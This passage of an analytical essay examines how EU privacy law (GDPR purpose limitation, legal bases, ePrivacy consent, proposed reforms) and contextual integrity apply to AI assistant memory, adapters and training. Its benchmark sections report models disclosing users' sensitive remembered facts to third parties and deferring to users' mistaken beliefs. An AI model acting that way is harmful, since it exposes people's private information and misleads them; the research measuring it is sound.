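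Ana's own adapter is an easier case because the company keeps the file under her account and made it to reproduce her preferences. It clearly relates to her, even though it consists of weights. Hamburg's reasons for exempting a shared model, whose weights aren't tied to any one person, don't apply here. In the EU she should therefore be able to have the whole adapter erased when the conditions for erasure are met. A right of access would help her less, because she couldn't read the file.

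### Memory on a phone and the rule on cookies

Companies can avoid some of these problems by keeping memory on the user's device, but in Europe a different rule may then apply. Article 5(3) of the ePrivacy Directive, the source of Europe's cookie banners, requires consent before anyone stores information on a person's device or reads information already there, unless this is strictly necessary for a service the person has explicitly requested. Zhang and Zhu (2026) argue in *Memory as cookies?* that this rule covers AI memory on a phone or computer.

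They find that memory meets all three conditions: there must be information, it must be on equipment associated with the user, and it must be stored or accessed. Conversations and preferences are information, a phone is equipment associated with the user, and a memory feature both writes the information and reads it back. They add that memory, like cookies, recognises a returning user and personalises the service.

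They don't mention one consequence of the first condition. Article 5(3) covers information of any kind, so a text file about Ana's diet and an adapter trained on her recipes would need consent on the same terms, although the AI Act's definition distinguishes between them.

The wording of Article 5(3) is broader than its purpose. Lawmakers wrote it to keep outsiders from reaching into people's devices, and a critic could reply that a file that never leaves Ana's phone gives outsiders nothing. But the article covers storing as well as reading, so a manufacturer whose software writes the file might still need consent.

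Much would then depend on the exception for services that the user has requested. If Ana tells her phone to remember that she has kidney disease, saving the note is necessary to do what she asked. If the software picks the fact out of a conversation about soup, the company would find it harder to argue that saving it was necessary. Most memories seem to be saved without an explicit request, as about 95 per cent were in the audits of ChatGPT. ChatGPT keeps its memories on OpenAI's servers, but an assistant that keeps them on a phone could well behave similarly. The company might argue that Ana requested an assistant with memory when she turned the feature on, but that argument is weaker if the feature was on from the start.

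Zhang and Zhu don't welcome every consequence of their own argument. They cite earlier research that counted 22 separate legal requirements for a valid cookie banner, most of which nobody can properly check. A pending reform of EU data law, separate from the AI Act amendment, proposes a narrow exception for services the user explicitly requests, and they suggest adding a passage that applies it to memory. Without some such change, the rule could encourage a company to move Ana's notes from her phone to its own servers to avoid asking for consent under Article 5(3). The GDPR would still apply there, but the company's staff, and anyone who broke in, could read the notes.

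## Does purpose limitation separate serving a user from improving a model?

The GDPR requires a company to decide what it wants Ana's notes for, wherever it keeps them. This rule, called purpose limitation, is the closest European law comes to the purpose test, because it applies to both saved notes and fine-tuned models. Under this rule, a company can use her message both to suggest dinner and to develop a model if it justifies each use separately.

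### The compatibility test

Under Article 5(1)(b) of the GDPR, a company may collect personal data only for "specified, explicit and legitimate" purposes and may not later use the data in a way that is incompatible with them. A different purpose can still be compatible. Funta and Kohlenz (2026), in an article on the GDPR and machine learning, describe the rule as a framework that permits a change of purpose under narrow conditions.

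Article 6(4) lists five factors that the company has to consider:

- any link between the original purpose and the new one
- the context in which it collected the data, especially its relationship with the person
- the nature of the data, in particular whether they concern health or another specially protected subject
- the possible consequences for the person
- safeguards, such as encryption or pseudonymisation, which replaces names and other identifiers with codes

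Thomas Helbing's *Change of Purpose (Article 6(4) GDPR)*, a lawyer's guide, explains that context includes what the person could reasonably expect and that serious consequences make the test stricter. The GDPR gives no formula for combining the factors. The company makes the assessment itself, and a regulator or court may later disagree. According to the Law Society of Ireland's *Subjects’ data and GDPR*, the company can skip the assessment if the person consents to the new use, or if the use serves certain purposes such as scientific research or statistics.

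Suppose a company collected Ana's message only to help her plan dinners. Answering her is the original purpose, so there is nothing to assess.

Saving a note for next week's dinners is closely linked to that purpose. The note concerns her health, which counts against any further use. But she would probably expect an assistant to remember her diet, and she can read and delete the note. The company would find it harder to justify using it to choose a restaurant for a work lunch, because the suggestion might reveal her illness to colleagues.

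An adapter that the company tunes on Ana's messages and uses only for her has the same purpose as the note. Storing the information in weights instead of text matters only for the last two factors. Ana can't read or correct an adapter, so a mistake in it could affect her for longer, and the company would need some other safeguard, such as retraining the adapter when she asks.

Improving the shared model is less closely linked to her dinners. The company might use her conversation to teach the model better recipes for kidney patients, which would keep to the same subject but benefit other people. She may not expect this, and nobody can reliably remove what the model learns. The company's case would be stronger if it first removed everything that could identify her. Training on what she said about her illness is doubtful, but training on her remark that she owns a slow cooker might well be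 acceptable.

Selecting advertisements is the use least likely to satisfy purpose limitation. Someone with kidney disease who asks for recipes doesn't expect her illness to determine which products she sees advertised, and an advertisement for kidney-friendly meals could reveal it to anyone looking at her screen.

This assumes that the company started with a single purpose, but in practice companies list several. Google tells Gemini users that it uses their data to provide, maintain and improve its services and to develop new ones, and that these uses extend to its generative models. If a company tells Ana before she types anything that it uses messages to improve its models, it collects her message for that purpose as well as to serve her. Training on it is then not a change of purpose, so the compatibility test doesn't apply.

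The test therefore matters most for old data. When Anthropic began asking consumers in 2025 whether it could train on their chats, it gave them a choice and limited the new terms to new or resumed conversations. If it had rewritten its terms and trained on everything it already held, European users could have objected that they wrote those messages under different terms. For messages Ana writes today, the limits come from the requirement that a purpose be specific and from a separate rule on legal bases.

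### Contract, legitimate interests and consent

Every use of personal data needs one of six legal bases, three of which matter here: the use is necessary to perform a contract with the person, the company has legitimate interests that the person's rights don't override, or the person has consented.

The European Data Protection Board (EDPB) interprets the first one strictly. Its *Guidelines 2/2019* (2019), which cover contracts for online services, require a use to be objectively necessary for the service. A use isn't necessary if the company has a realistic, less intrusive alternative. For example, an online shop needs a customer's home address to deliver a parcel there, but not if the customer chooses to collect it from a pick-up point. Mentioning a use in the terms of service doesn't make it necessary.

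On this reading, the company can rely on contract to answer Ana but generally not to improve the service, because people usually sign up for a service that already exists. If Ana complains that a recipe contains too much potassium, the company can still rely on contract to correct the recipe, because contract covers fixing mistakes in what a customer received. It needs another legal basis to change how the model treats kidney diets for everyone, even if the same complaint prompted both corrections.

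Personalisation falls in between. The EDPB accepts that it can be necessary when it is an intrinsic and expected part of a service. That depends on the nature of the service, how the company promotes it, what an average user expects and whether the service works without personalisation. A hotel search site that profiles a user's typical spending to recommend hotels fails this test because it could find hotels from the search alone. A marketplace that suggests products to keep people browsing also fails.

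It is unclear whether memory is a necessary part of an AI assistant. Companies advertise assistants that know their users, so people may come to expect memory. But ChatGPT works with memory turned off, which suggests that memory isn't necessary for answering questions. The company's best argument is that memory is a separate service. The guidelines require a company that bundles several services to assess each one separately, and if Ana switches memory on herself, the company can't provide that service without storing something about her. Even then, the company might not be able to justify an adapter, because a note she can read is usually a less intrusive way to remember her diet.

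The law firm Hogan Lovells criticised the draft guidelines in *The EDPB’s Narrow View of Contractual Necessity*, calling them the "narrowest possible interpretation" of the rule. The Court of Justice later took a similarly narrow view in a July 2023 case between Meta and Germany's competition authority. It held that a use must be objectively indispensable to the contract, and doubted that a social network needs to personalise content to provide its service.

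Google divides the uses in a similar way. It relies on contract to answer Gemini users, on legitimate interests to improve its models, and on consent for Memory. But it also relies on legitimate interests to customise Gemini, such as by using past conversations to make answers more relevant, which is much of what a memory does. The choice of basis matters to Ana because she can withdraw consent at any time, whereas Google can refuse her objection to a use based on legitimate interests if it has compelling grounds.

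A company that relies on legitimate interests must identify the interest, show that it needs the data, and weigh its interest against the effects on people's rights, according to a PPC Land article on the EU's data protection authorities. Courts have not settled how this test applies to training on private conversations. In the Meta case, the Court of Justice accepted that improving a product could be a legitimate interest, but doubted that it outweighed users' rights when Meta collected more data than users could reasonably expect. In May 2025 a court in Cologne refused to stop Meta from training AI on adult users' public posts. Because those posts were public, the ruling is a weaker precedent for a message Ana sent to an assistant in private.

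Article 9 of the GDPR prohibits the use of health data, such as Ana's kidney disease, unless one of its exceptions also applies. Necessity for a contract is not one of them, as the EDPB points out, and neither is a legitimate interest. If no other exception fits, the company needs her explicit consent, even to adapt a recipe to her disease. Google warns Gemini users not to enter confidential information that they wouldn't want a reviewer to see or Google to use for improvement, but a warning isn't an exception under Article 9.

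| Use of Ana's message | Compatible with planning her dinners? | Likely legal basis, apart from health data |
|---|---|---|
| Answering her now | It is the original purpose | Contract |
| Saving a note for later | Probably, for later meals | Consent, legitimate interests, or contract if she asked for memory |
| Tuning an adapter for her | Probably, with good safeguards | As for the note, if a note wouldn't do |
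| Improving the shared model | Doubtful for her illness | Legitimate interests or consent |
| Selecting advertisements | Probably not | Consent |

The largest difference in the table is between the third and fourth rows. Both involve fitting weights to her messages, but the fourth does so to serve everyone rather than just her.

### When a supplier becomes a controller

Under the GDPR, a controller is an organisation that decides why and how to use personal data, and a processor is one that handles data on a controller's behalf. If a recipe app pays an AI company to answer Ana's questions, the app's developer is normally the controller and the AI company is its processor. The AI company may then use her messages only on the developer's documented instructions.

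Under Article 28(10), a processor that breaks this rule by deciding the purposes and means itself counts as a controller for that use. If the AI company trains its own general model on Ana's messages, it is a controller for the training but remains a processor for the answers. It needs its own legal basis for the training, must tell her about it, and must handle her requests for access or erasure. The app's developer also has a problem, because it collected her messages to suggest recipes and has let another company use them to train a model.

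Under 2022 guidance from France's data protection authority, the CNIL, a supplier can lawfully reuse a client's data only if the client applies the compatibility test to that particular reuse and then authorises it in writing. A blanket permission isn't enough. The CNIL thought that improving a cloud service might pass the test with suitable safeguards, such as anonymisation, but that marketing to the client's customers was unlikely to. California is more lenient, because service providers there don't need such an authorisation to improve their own services.

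A supplier can train a model on user data and remain a processor. This is the case if the recipe app's developer instructs the AI company to fine-tune a model on Ana's messages for use only in the app. The company can become a controller without any training if it copies notes about Ana from the app into the memory of its own consumer assistant. A business customer that checks only whether its supplier trains on its data would miss this copying.

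### Advertisements from chats and memories

Advertising is the clearest example of a company using a conversation for another purpose without training on it. *You Trust Your Chatbot With Everything. Should You?* (Christakis, 2026), a comparison of five chatbot providers' policies, reports that OpenAI began testing advertisements in ChatGPT in the United States in February 2026. The test covered logged-in adults on the free plan and on Go, a cheap subscription. OpenAI personalises the advertisements by default and, if memory is also on, uses past chats and stored memories to select them.

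Earlier, in December 2025, Meta started using people's conversations with its assistant, Meta AI, to choose the posts and advertisements they see on its platforms, though not at first in the EU or the United Kingdom. In Meta's example, someone who chats about hiking may later see advertisements for hiking boots. Meta said it wouldn't use conversations about certain sensitive subjects, including health, to select advertisements.

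Suppose a less careful company shows Ana an advertisement for low-potassium ready meals because her memory contains the note about her kidneys. Its software can pick the advertisement the way it retrieves a memory, by comparing embeddings, so no weights need to change. The company could therefore keep a promise never to train on her data. Under the behaviour test, this use does count as training, because the note lastingly changes which advertisements she sees. But using the note for recipes also counts as training under that test, so only the purpose test distinguishes the two uses.

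In its guidelines, the EDPB says behavioural advertising isn't necessary for a contract just because it funds the service, since a company can deliver the service without it. So the company can't rely on its contract with Ana for such advertising, even if it pays for her free recipes. The EDPB adds that people have an absolute right to object to the use of their data for direct marketing. The contract also doesn't cover using one person's data to find similar people. If the company studied Ana's chats to learn what kidney patients buy and then advertised to other patients, it would need another legal basis for that too.

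Google says it doesn't use Gemini chats to show ads and will tell users if this changes. Christakis questions whether companies that now present their chatbots as ad-free will keep them that way as the incentive to make money from them grows. If one of them introduced ads, the notes it had already saved would be a good case for the compatibility test, because people would have shared the information before the company had any advertising purpose.

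### Is "improving our services" a purpose?

Requiring purposes to be specific should prevent a company from listing everything it might ever want to do. The EDPB repeats earlier guidance that a purpose must be detailed enough to determine which uses it includes. Without more detail, "improving users' experience" is usually too vague. "Improving our services" seems no better, since it could refer to a spelling checker, next year's model or a product that doesn't exist yet.

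Google gives more detail in its Gemini notice. It lists using chats to make its models' answers safer and more accurate, and to learn which model should handle which request. Those descriptions would let a regulator check whether a particular use falls within them. But Google also lists developing new products and features that are useful to its users, which excludes very little.

General-purpose models make the problem worse because a developer that fine-tunes one on Ana's messages can't list everything people will do with it. They may use it to write a poem, a contract or a program. In its 2024 guidance on AI development, the CNIL says the developer can instead describe the type of model and the capabilities it could technically have. This works better for a narrow model than for a current assistant, whose capabilities include most things people do with text.

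It seems more useful to describe the training than the model. "We use conversations about diets to reduce dangerous advice to people with chronic illnesses" is a specific purpose, even if the resulting model also writes poems. Ana could decide whether she objected to that, and a regulator could ask why the company had included her question about car insurance. Companies may resist giving this much detail because they often collect conversations before they know what they will need them for, but purpose limitation exists to restrict that practice.

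Developers also argue that improvement is part of the service. Ana's assistant is good at recipes partly because its maker learned from earlier users, and she expects it to keep improving. Google makes a similar argument, saying that improving its models serves its users' interests as well as its own. This is a good reason to count improvement as a legitimate interest, but it doesn't show that the company needs Ana's own messages to serve her. ChatGPT still answers people who have opted out of training, which suggests that a company can serve users without training on their messages.

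Safety is harder to separate from improvement. If the assistant recommends a dangerous amount of potassium, its maker has to investigate and may need to retrain the model to fix the fault. Christakis recommends that companies separate analytics, safety and training in their settings and explanations, so that users can accept a safety review without accepting the other uses. For subjects such as health, he proposes a "Sealed Mode" that would exclude training and advertising, keep personalisation within that mode and minimise staff access. Encryption and other technical limits would help enforce these restrictions. The assistant could still remember Ana's diet for her next recipe, but its maker would find it much harder to use the same note for another purpose.

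### The proposed changes to the GDPR

In November 2025, the European Commission proposed to settle the legal basis for AI. Its draft Article 88c, quoted by the law firm Taylor Wessing (2025), would let a company rely on legitimate interests to process personal data for the "development and operation of an AI system". According to Digital Watch's *Proposed GDPR changes target AI development*, companies would still have to weigh their interests against people's rights, and people would have an unconditional right to object.

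The EDPB and the European Data Protection Supervisor, who monitors the EU's own institutions, thought the article unnecessary. In their joint opinion of February 2026, summarised in the EDPB's *Digital Omnibus*, they noted that legitimate interests can already cover developing and using AI models in some cases. The member states seemed to agree at first. Agence Europe's *EU Council definitively closes door to use of personal data by AI* reported in April that they opposed the new article, and a draft of 21 May still left it out, according to Truth on the Market's *EU Digital Omnibus Hands the Wheel to the Referee* (2026).

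On 21 October 2026 the Council, which represents the member states, changed course and agreed on a negotiating position that restores the rule as Article 88bis. Cornelißen (2026) explains in *Daten-Omnibus* that companies could rely on legitimate interests, without consent, both to develop and to operate AI. The balancing test would remain, and people could object to any processing for AI, whatever its legal basis.

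The privacy group noyb calls the plan a "digital expropriation" in *AI* (2026). It argues that companies' interests would automatically prevail, even for chats that people wrote decades ago, and that the safeguards only repeat existing law. The claim that companies would automatically prevail goes too far if the balancing test remains as Cornelißen describes. *The Digital Omnibus*, by the digital rights network EDRi, makes the point more carefully, warning that a special rule for AI could create a presumption that reusing data on a large scale is acceptable. A legal basis doesn't by itself show that a new purpose is compatible with the old one, so a company that wanted to train on ten-year-old messages should still have to pass the test in Article 6(4).

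Noyb is partly right about the safeguards. The right to object in Article 21 doesn't currently apply to every legal basis, so extending it to all AI processing would be new. But the Article 21 right is weaker than the unconditional right the Commission had in mind, because Ana would normally have to give reasons connected with her own situation, and the company could refuse if it had compelling grounds.

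The words "development and operation" matter most here because answering Ana, remembering her diet, tuning her adapter and training the shared model each count as one or the other. A company could therefore rely on the same article for all four. Keeping her note might still pass the balancing test more easily than training the shared model would, but the choice of legal basis would no longer separate serving from improving as clearly as it does under the guidelines on contracts.

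The Council would also create a narrow exception for health data and other sensitive information that ends up in training data incidentally. A company couldn't collect such data on purpose. If it found any, it would have to delete the data or, where that was technically impossible, keep the data out of the model's answers and away from third parties. The exception would fit Ana's illness if her message were one of millions of ordinary conversations in a training set. It would fit a memory much less well, because software that saves "has kidney disease" has selected that fact for use. A company might then need her explicit consent for the memory but not for an incidental mention of the illness in its training data.

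Under another part of the Council's position, pseudonymised data would not count as personal for a third party that couldn't identify the people behind them, although a processor would remain subject to the GDPR. An AI company that bought recipe chats without names might therefore fall outside the GDPR altogether, but only if it couldn't identify Ana from the text. That condition would be hard to meet if she mentioned her clinic and her home town.

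Some companies might also try to describe model development as scientific research, which has more generous rules on further use. Changes proposed in a Council of the EU note from April would make that harder. They would define research by features such as independence, a contribution to the public interest and verifiable results, and restore a reference to the compatibility test that the Commission had left out.

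None of these changes is law yet. Rudl (2026), in *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz*, reports that the European Parliament expects to agree on its position in February 2027, after which it will negotiate with the Council and the Commission. Members of the Parliament have already proposed more than 1,000 amendments on the GDPR and ePrivacy, by noyb's count.

The Council of Europe, which is separate from the EU, is preparing guidance on language models under its data protection treaty, Convention 108. The *Draft Guidelines on Privacy and Data Protection* (version of 12 May 2026) would explain the treaty without changing it. They list purpose limitation among the principles that are difficult to apply to language models, partly because people often can't find out what a system has used their data for. The draft treats memorisation as a risk of the model and adaptation after release as a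 risk of the system around it, and it requires companies to assess both. It warns that a risk assessment doesn't make a use lawful. If the assessment shows that a use is incompatible with the treaty, further safeguards may not be enough, and the company may have to redesign the system or abandon that use.

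## What does contextual integrity say about memory and training?

None of the three tests distinguishes a helpful use of Ana's saved note from one that could keep her from getting a job. Suppose she asks her assistant to draft a job application, and the draft explains a gap in her work history by mentioning her kidney disease. As with her recipes, this is training under the behaviour test but not under the weights or purpose tests. The two uses differ in who receives the information and on what terms. Both are central to contextual integrity, a theory of privacy that the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum (2004) introduced in *Privacy as Contextual Integrity*.

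### Norms of information flow

Nissenbaum's article on public surveillance argued that every area of life has norms about which information people may pass on and to whom, and that a practice violates privacy when it breaks those norms. Zimmer (2005), in *Privacy as Contextual Integrity (Part 2)*, gives the example of medicine, where it is appropriate for patients to share their physical condition but not their salary. On Nissenbaum's account, street cameras and shoppers' loyalty cards can violate privacy even though they record things people do in the open. There is little reason to object to them if privacy protects only secrets and private places. In her book *Privacy in Context* (2009), Nissenbaum added that people who complain about lost privacy object to improper sharing, not to sharing itself, which social life depends on.

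A context, in this theory, is a part of social life such as health care, hiring or education, with its own roles, activities, norms and values. It is unrelated to the text a model receives, which engineers also call context. Shvartzshnaider and Duddu (2025), in *Position*, a paper on how researchers apply the theory to language models, list five parameters that describe a flow of information:

- the subject, whom the information is about
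- the sender
- the recipient
- the type of information
- the transmission principle, meaning the conditions under which the information moves, such as "in confidence" or "for a medical check-up"

Contextual integrity describes a flow of information by five parameters: the sender, the recipient, the subject, the type of information and the terms on which it is shared. A patient who tells her doctor about her illness in confidence is following the norms of health care. If the doctor then tells her employer, the subject and the information are the same, but the disclosure breaks those norms. An analysis that leaves out any of the five parameters is inconclusive. It also has to specify the roles of the sender and recipient, because a doctor who learns something as a doctor isn't allowed to use it as a landlord.

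A practice that breaks a norm may still be acceptable, since new practices often break norms and some are improvements. privaci.info's *Privacy in Context / Interactive Glossary* distinguishes flows that conform to a norm, flows that breach one, and flows that no existing norm covers. The last two need further evaluation at three levels: who gains and who loses, how the practice affects general values such as fairness, and whether it serves the aims of the social context. For example, American doctors have to report certain diseases to the authorities. Patients may feel that this breaks medical confidentiality, but it protects public health, which is one of medicine's aims.

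### Three flows of one diagnosis

Ana originally told the assistant about her kidneys in order to get a week of dinners. The company could then use the information in three ways, with Ana as the subject each time:

| | Next week's recipe | Job application | Training the shared model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sender | The assistant, from its memory | The assistant, writing as Ana | The company, from its stored chats |
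| Recipient | Ana | An employer | The company's model developers, and possibly other users |
| Type of information | Her diagnosis | Her diagnosis | Her diagnosis and the conversation around it |
| Transmission principle | To plan her own meals | To decide whether to hire her | To build a product for everyone, with no reliable way to withdraw |

The recipe is closest to the original exchange. Memory changes the transmission principle, because Ana disclosed the fact for one conversation and the assistant is still using it a week later. But the information comes back to her, for the purpose she had in mind, and she would probably rather not repeat it.

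In the job application, the recipient and the transmission principle change, and the flow breaks a settled norm that applicants decide for themselves whether to mention an illness. The flow is hard to justify on any of the three levels. The employer learns something it could hold against Ana, which is unfair, and a diagnosis seldom helps an employer judge who can do the work. The answer would be different if Ana had asked for help requesting time off for hospital appointments, because the employer would then need to know something about her health.

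Training on Ana's message changes its recipient, even if the finished model never repeats a word she wrote. She was talking to a kitchen helper, and her message has now gone to a product developer. The same company fills both roles, but under contextual integrity they count as different recipients. The transmission principle has also changed, from helping her cook to improving answers for everyone. Similarly, if Ana's doctor let a publisher read her file to write a better textbook on diet, the doctor would have shared it with someone new, whether or not the book mentioned her.

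Only the last of these three uses is training, yet the job application could easily harm Ana more, because it gives her diagnosis, with her name attached, to someone who is deciding whether to employ her. Training on a large dataset is unlikely to expose a detail she mentioned once. A promise not to train on her data would therefore not protect her from the more serious harm.

Training can also be the greater risk. Ana can't see what enters a training set, whereas she can read a draft application and delete the sentence about her kidneys, as long as the assistant shows her the draft before sending it. Training is also the greater risk if her conversation goes into a small fine-tuning set, or if a reviewer who reads it happens to know her.

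### How often assistants misplace a memory

In *CIMemories*, Mireshghallah, Mangaokar and colleagues (2025) tested almost exactly the job application problem. They created ten fictional people, each with about 147 facts on subjects such as health, money, housing and relationships. They gave a model all of one person's facts, in the format ChatGPT used for its memories, and asked it to write a message to a recipient such as a landlord, a loan officer or an emergency room. Each person had about 46 of these tasks. In a typical task, seven facts were necessary to share and 84 were inappropriate. The researchers considered the rest ambiguous and didn't score them.

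Each model wrote five versions of every message, and another model checked which facts appeared in them. A fact counted as a violation if the model revealed it even once in any task where it didn't belong. The researchers also measured how many of the necessary facts the model included, because a model that revealed nothing would violate no one's privacy but would be useless.

| Model | Facts revealed at least once where they didn't belong | Necessary facts included |
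|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 15% | 44% |
| GPT-5 | 25% | 57% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 44% | 59% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 46% | 53% |
| Qwen-3 32B | 69% | 58% |

The 69 per cent doesn't mean that seven messages in ten contained a violation. If a model has a probability p of revealing a fact in any one message, its chance of revealing it at least once in n messages is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

If the assistant has a 0.5 per cent chance of mentioning Ana's kidneys in a message where they don't belong, the chance that it does so at least once is 18 per cent after 40 such messages and 63 per cent after 200. GPT-5's violation rate accumulated similarly, rising from 0.1 per cent after one task to 9.6 per cent after 40 tasks, and it reached 25.1 per cent when the model wrote each message five times. The cumulative figure is more relevant to someone who uses an assistant every day, because a single disclosure is enough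 for an employer to learn about an illness.

Some violations were glaring. Models told a landlord, in a letter about a lease, that the tenant's nursing licence had been suspended, gave a benefits coordinator the case number of a divorce, and told a loan officer how much weight an applicant had lost. More often, the models chose the right subject but shared too many facts about it. GPT-5 gave a financial aid office 82 per cent of the financial facts it needed, but also 14 per cent of those it didn't need. Telling GPT-5 to be stricter reduced the violations but also made it leave out necessary facts. Violations also rose as the researchers added more facts to the memory that were inappropriate to share, so the risk to Ana would probably grow the longer she used the assistant.

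All these models date from 2025 or earlier. *PersistBench* (Pulipaka, Chen and colleagues, 2026) includes somewhat newer ones and tests whether memories from one part of a user's life distort answers about another. It covers 18 models and 200 such cases, and counts a case as a failure if any of three answers used an irrelevant memory inappropriately. The median failure rate was 53 per cent, with a range from 4 per cent for GPT-5.2 to 91 per cent for a version of Qwen3. These rates are much higher than a user would meet in ordinary conversation, because the researchers used a search procedure to find cases where models fail. When they swapped memories between cases at random, failures fell by a factor of two to twelve.

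GPT-5.2 had a low rate of letting in irrelevant memories, but it failed to make proper use of relevant ones in 23 per cent of a separate set of cases. Claude Opus 4.5 failed in only 2 per cent of those cases, but it let irrelevant memories into 18 per cent of the first set. Ana would want an assistant that leaves out irrelevant memories but still remembers her kidney condition when helping with dinner.

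Many of the failures in this test aren't privacy violations in Nissenbaum's sense, because the answer goes back to the user who supplied the memory. Pulipaka and colleagues also found that when the memory contained a user's beliefs, models deferred to those beliefs on questions that called for an objective answer, with a median failure rate of 98 per cent. If Ana's profile recorded her belief that herbal tea cures kidney disease, the assistant might agree with her, and she would be worse off even though no information had reached the wrong recipient.

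Training can make a model more likely to misuse memory. *Privacy Collapse* (2026) reports that fine-tuning a model to be helpful can weaken its ability to tell necessary memories from inappropriate ones, as measured on the CIMemories tasks. For example, one model mentioned an inheritance dispute in a visa application. *BenchPreS*, which tests how models use remembered preferences in messages to third parties, found that the models that followed preferences most faithfully also applied them more often where they didn't belong. So a company could fine-tune a model only on other people's conversations and still make Ana's assistant more likely to mention her kidneys to an employer.

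### What users consider appropriate

Tran, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Privacy Norms Around LLM-Based Chatbots*, asked 300 American ChatGPT users to rate the appropriateness of short scenarios in which someone shared their conversations with another organisation. Each person rated 30 scenarios, which varied at random in seven details, including the recipient, the purpose, the subject of the conversations and whether the user had consented. The average rating was 37.6 on a scale from 0 to 100.

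The theory suggests that ratings should differ greatly by recipient and purpose, but the researchers found no large differences. Participants rated an insurance company about the same as a hospital, and training future AI models about the same as improving the user's experience or personalising advertisements. Only procedure affected the ratings, which fell by 4.2 points if users weren't told about the collection, compared with being asked first, by 2.0 if personally identifying information remained, and by 1.4 if the conversations weren't anonymised. Even these effects are small. With consent, anonymisation and identifying details removed, the model's estimate for the baseline scenario was still 41, below the neutral point of 50.

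This result seems to count against contextual integrity, and against the view that people care about training in particular. The estimates are precise enough that training and improving the user's experience are unlikely to have differed by more than about three points. But every scenario involved sending conversations to an outside organisation for some further purpose. None described an assistant using a conversation to help the person who wrote it, so the study couldn't show whether people distinguish that from training. Participants may have applied a single norm, that a chat should stay where it is, and treated sending it to any recipient as a breach.

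Another part of the survey suggests that they do make some such distinction. Participants were asked whether they would give chatbots access to their chat history in return for more personalised answers. The average response was 63, on the willing side of neutral, compared with 17 for access to their email. The wording differs too much from the scenarios for an exact comparison, but many people who disliked anyone passing on their chats seemed comfortable with an assistant using those chats to help them.

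*When Disability Disclosure Travels* (Taheri, Carrington and colleagues, 2026) sheds light on why people draw these lines, using interviews with 12 disabled American adults about what they tell AI assistants. The sample is too small to show how common any opinion is, but the interviews reveal a complication in the theory's list of parameters, because a single message goes to both the assistant and the company that stores the conversation. Six participants thought mainly of the assistant, which doesn't judge them, and found it easier to tell than other people. Three thought mainly of the company, and told the assistant less than they would tell a person they trusted. One participant, who had written about their disability in the assistant's instructions, wondered whether the company behind it had looked at those chats before rejecting them for an internship. Nothing in the interviews shows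 that it had, but if it had, this would be the job application problem without any draft or memory error.

Seven participants were glad that assistants remembered their disability, since explaining it repeatedly is tiring, especially for people who type slowly. But remembered information also ended up where it didn't belong. One participant, P2, had set up a separate nutrition adviser, then asked the ordinary assistant where to go for dinner with a friend. It replied that the plan didn't fit the diet. "I'm not asking the diet one!" P2 objected. Another participant researched something for a client and found that the assistant had recorded the client's affairs as the participant's own.

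Two participants judged an assistant's use of a memory by whether it was relevant to the task, and one of them also wanted the assistant to say where it got the information. By these tests, Ana could accept "I left out the potatoes because you told me about your kidneys," which is relevant and gives its source. An unexplained reference to her illness in a cover letter would fail both tests. But P2 pointed out that nobody can define in advance every situation in which a fact will be relevant.

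Five participants said they would be more comfortable with secondary uses if the company couldn't connect the data to them and used it for a collective benefit, such as research or correcting stereotypes about disabled people. The survey hadn't combined these conditions in this way. For these participants, training on their conversations could be acceptable despite the change in recipient, if they could support the new transmission principle.

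### Keeping memories apart

P2 used separate assistants to keep work and private life from mixing. In *Mitigating Over-Personalization in LLMs via Structured Memory*, Hannoon, Zhao and colleagues (2026) tried to get a similar effect within one assistant. They sorted memories under headings such as health, employment and finance, instead of giving a model the same memories in one long list. They then ran seven models on the PersistBench cases.

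With eleven fixed headings, irrelevant memories affected answers less often, by 5.7 percentage points on average. When the sorting software could add its own headings, such as family, the rate fell by 8.8 points, and the models also got slightly better at using relevant memories. DeepSeek-V3.2 improved the most, with its failure rate dropping from 69 to 55 per cent. That is useful for such a simple change, but most of the problem remains because the model still reads every memory. The headings also work badly for facts that belong in several places. Ana's kidney disease would go under health, but it matters most when she asks about cooking.

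Removing memories from the context has a much stronger effect. Hannoon and colleagues also tried including only the memories whose embeddings were similar enough to the question. The average failure rate fell from 56 to 24 per cent, but failures to use a relevant memory rose from 23 to 71 per cent. Pulipaka and colleagues pushed the same method far enough to eliminate the irrelevant memories, but the models then failed to use relevant ones 97 per cent of the time. They got a better balance when a separate language model chose what to include. Irrelevant memories then affected 31 per cent of cases instead of 50, and failures to use relevant ones rose only from 19 to 27 per cent.

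The rule that Liu proposes separates memories by audience instead of subject. If V is the set of current viewers and A is the set of people present when the assistant recorded a fact, the software uses the fact only if

V ⊆ A

Ana told the assistant about her kidneys in private, so A contains only her. In a group chat with two colleagues, V contains all three people. Because the colleagues are not in A, the software leaves the fact out of the context, and the model never sees it. In a test with 79 invented scenarios, no forbidden fact reached the context. The rule guarantees that result when it is applied correctly, so the test mainly shows that the software applied it correctly.

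The rule would stop an assistant from revealing Ana's illness in a conversation that included the employer. It might not prevent the mistake in her application, because when she asks for a draft in a private chat, she is the only current viewer and the software allows the fact. The system would have to count the eventual reader as a viewer too. But then, if she wanted to write to a new kidney specialist about her disease, the rule would exclude it from the letter because the specialist wasn't there when she first mentioned it. Liu accepts some overblocking in return for a simple guarantee. An audience rule covers only one of Nissenbaum's five parameters, and deciding sensibly what to include in the letter to the specialist also depends on why Ana is writing it.

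### Does the theory fit a general assistant?

People use the same chat window for recipes, medical questions and career advice, and they haven't had long to settle what should happen to the things they type there. The norms of hiring still apply to the job application, because they are much older than chatbots and cover the letter whoever drafts it. A critic could object that an assistant belongs to no particular social context, so its maker has no norms to break. That objection is more serious for training, where an old norm may not exist. Under privaci.info's third category, however, a missing norm is a reason to evaluate the practice, and the evaluation can reach a useful answer.

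If the company trains on Ana's conversation, it gets a better product and future kidney patients may get safer recipes, while Ana bears the risk of exposure. This raises a question of fairness, because people with illnesses supply the most useful conversations and also have the most to lose. If people start to hide their illnesses from the assistant for fear of training, it will also give them worse advice about diet. A company can answer most of these concerns if it takes only conversations about food, removes identifying details and uses them to make recipes safer, but not if it takes Ana's whole history for any future product. The comparison with disease reporting doesn't do much to justify the broader use, because doctors report specified diseases to a public authority, while a company chooses its own uses.

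The theory has more trouble with norms that change under pressure. If companies train on chats for long enough, people may come to expect it, and the flow will then conform to an established norm. Under privaci.info's procedure, the analysis would stop there without an evaluation. Shvartzshnaider and Duddu quote Nissenbaum's warning that norms may reveal "the oppressive victories of some interests over others". It would be safer to evaluate a practice with serious consequences even after people have got used to it.

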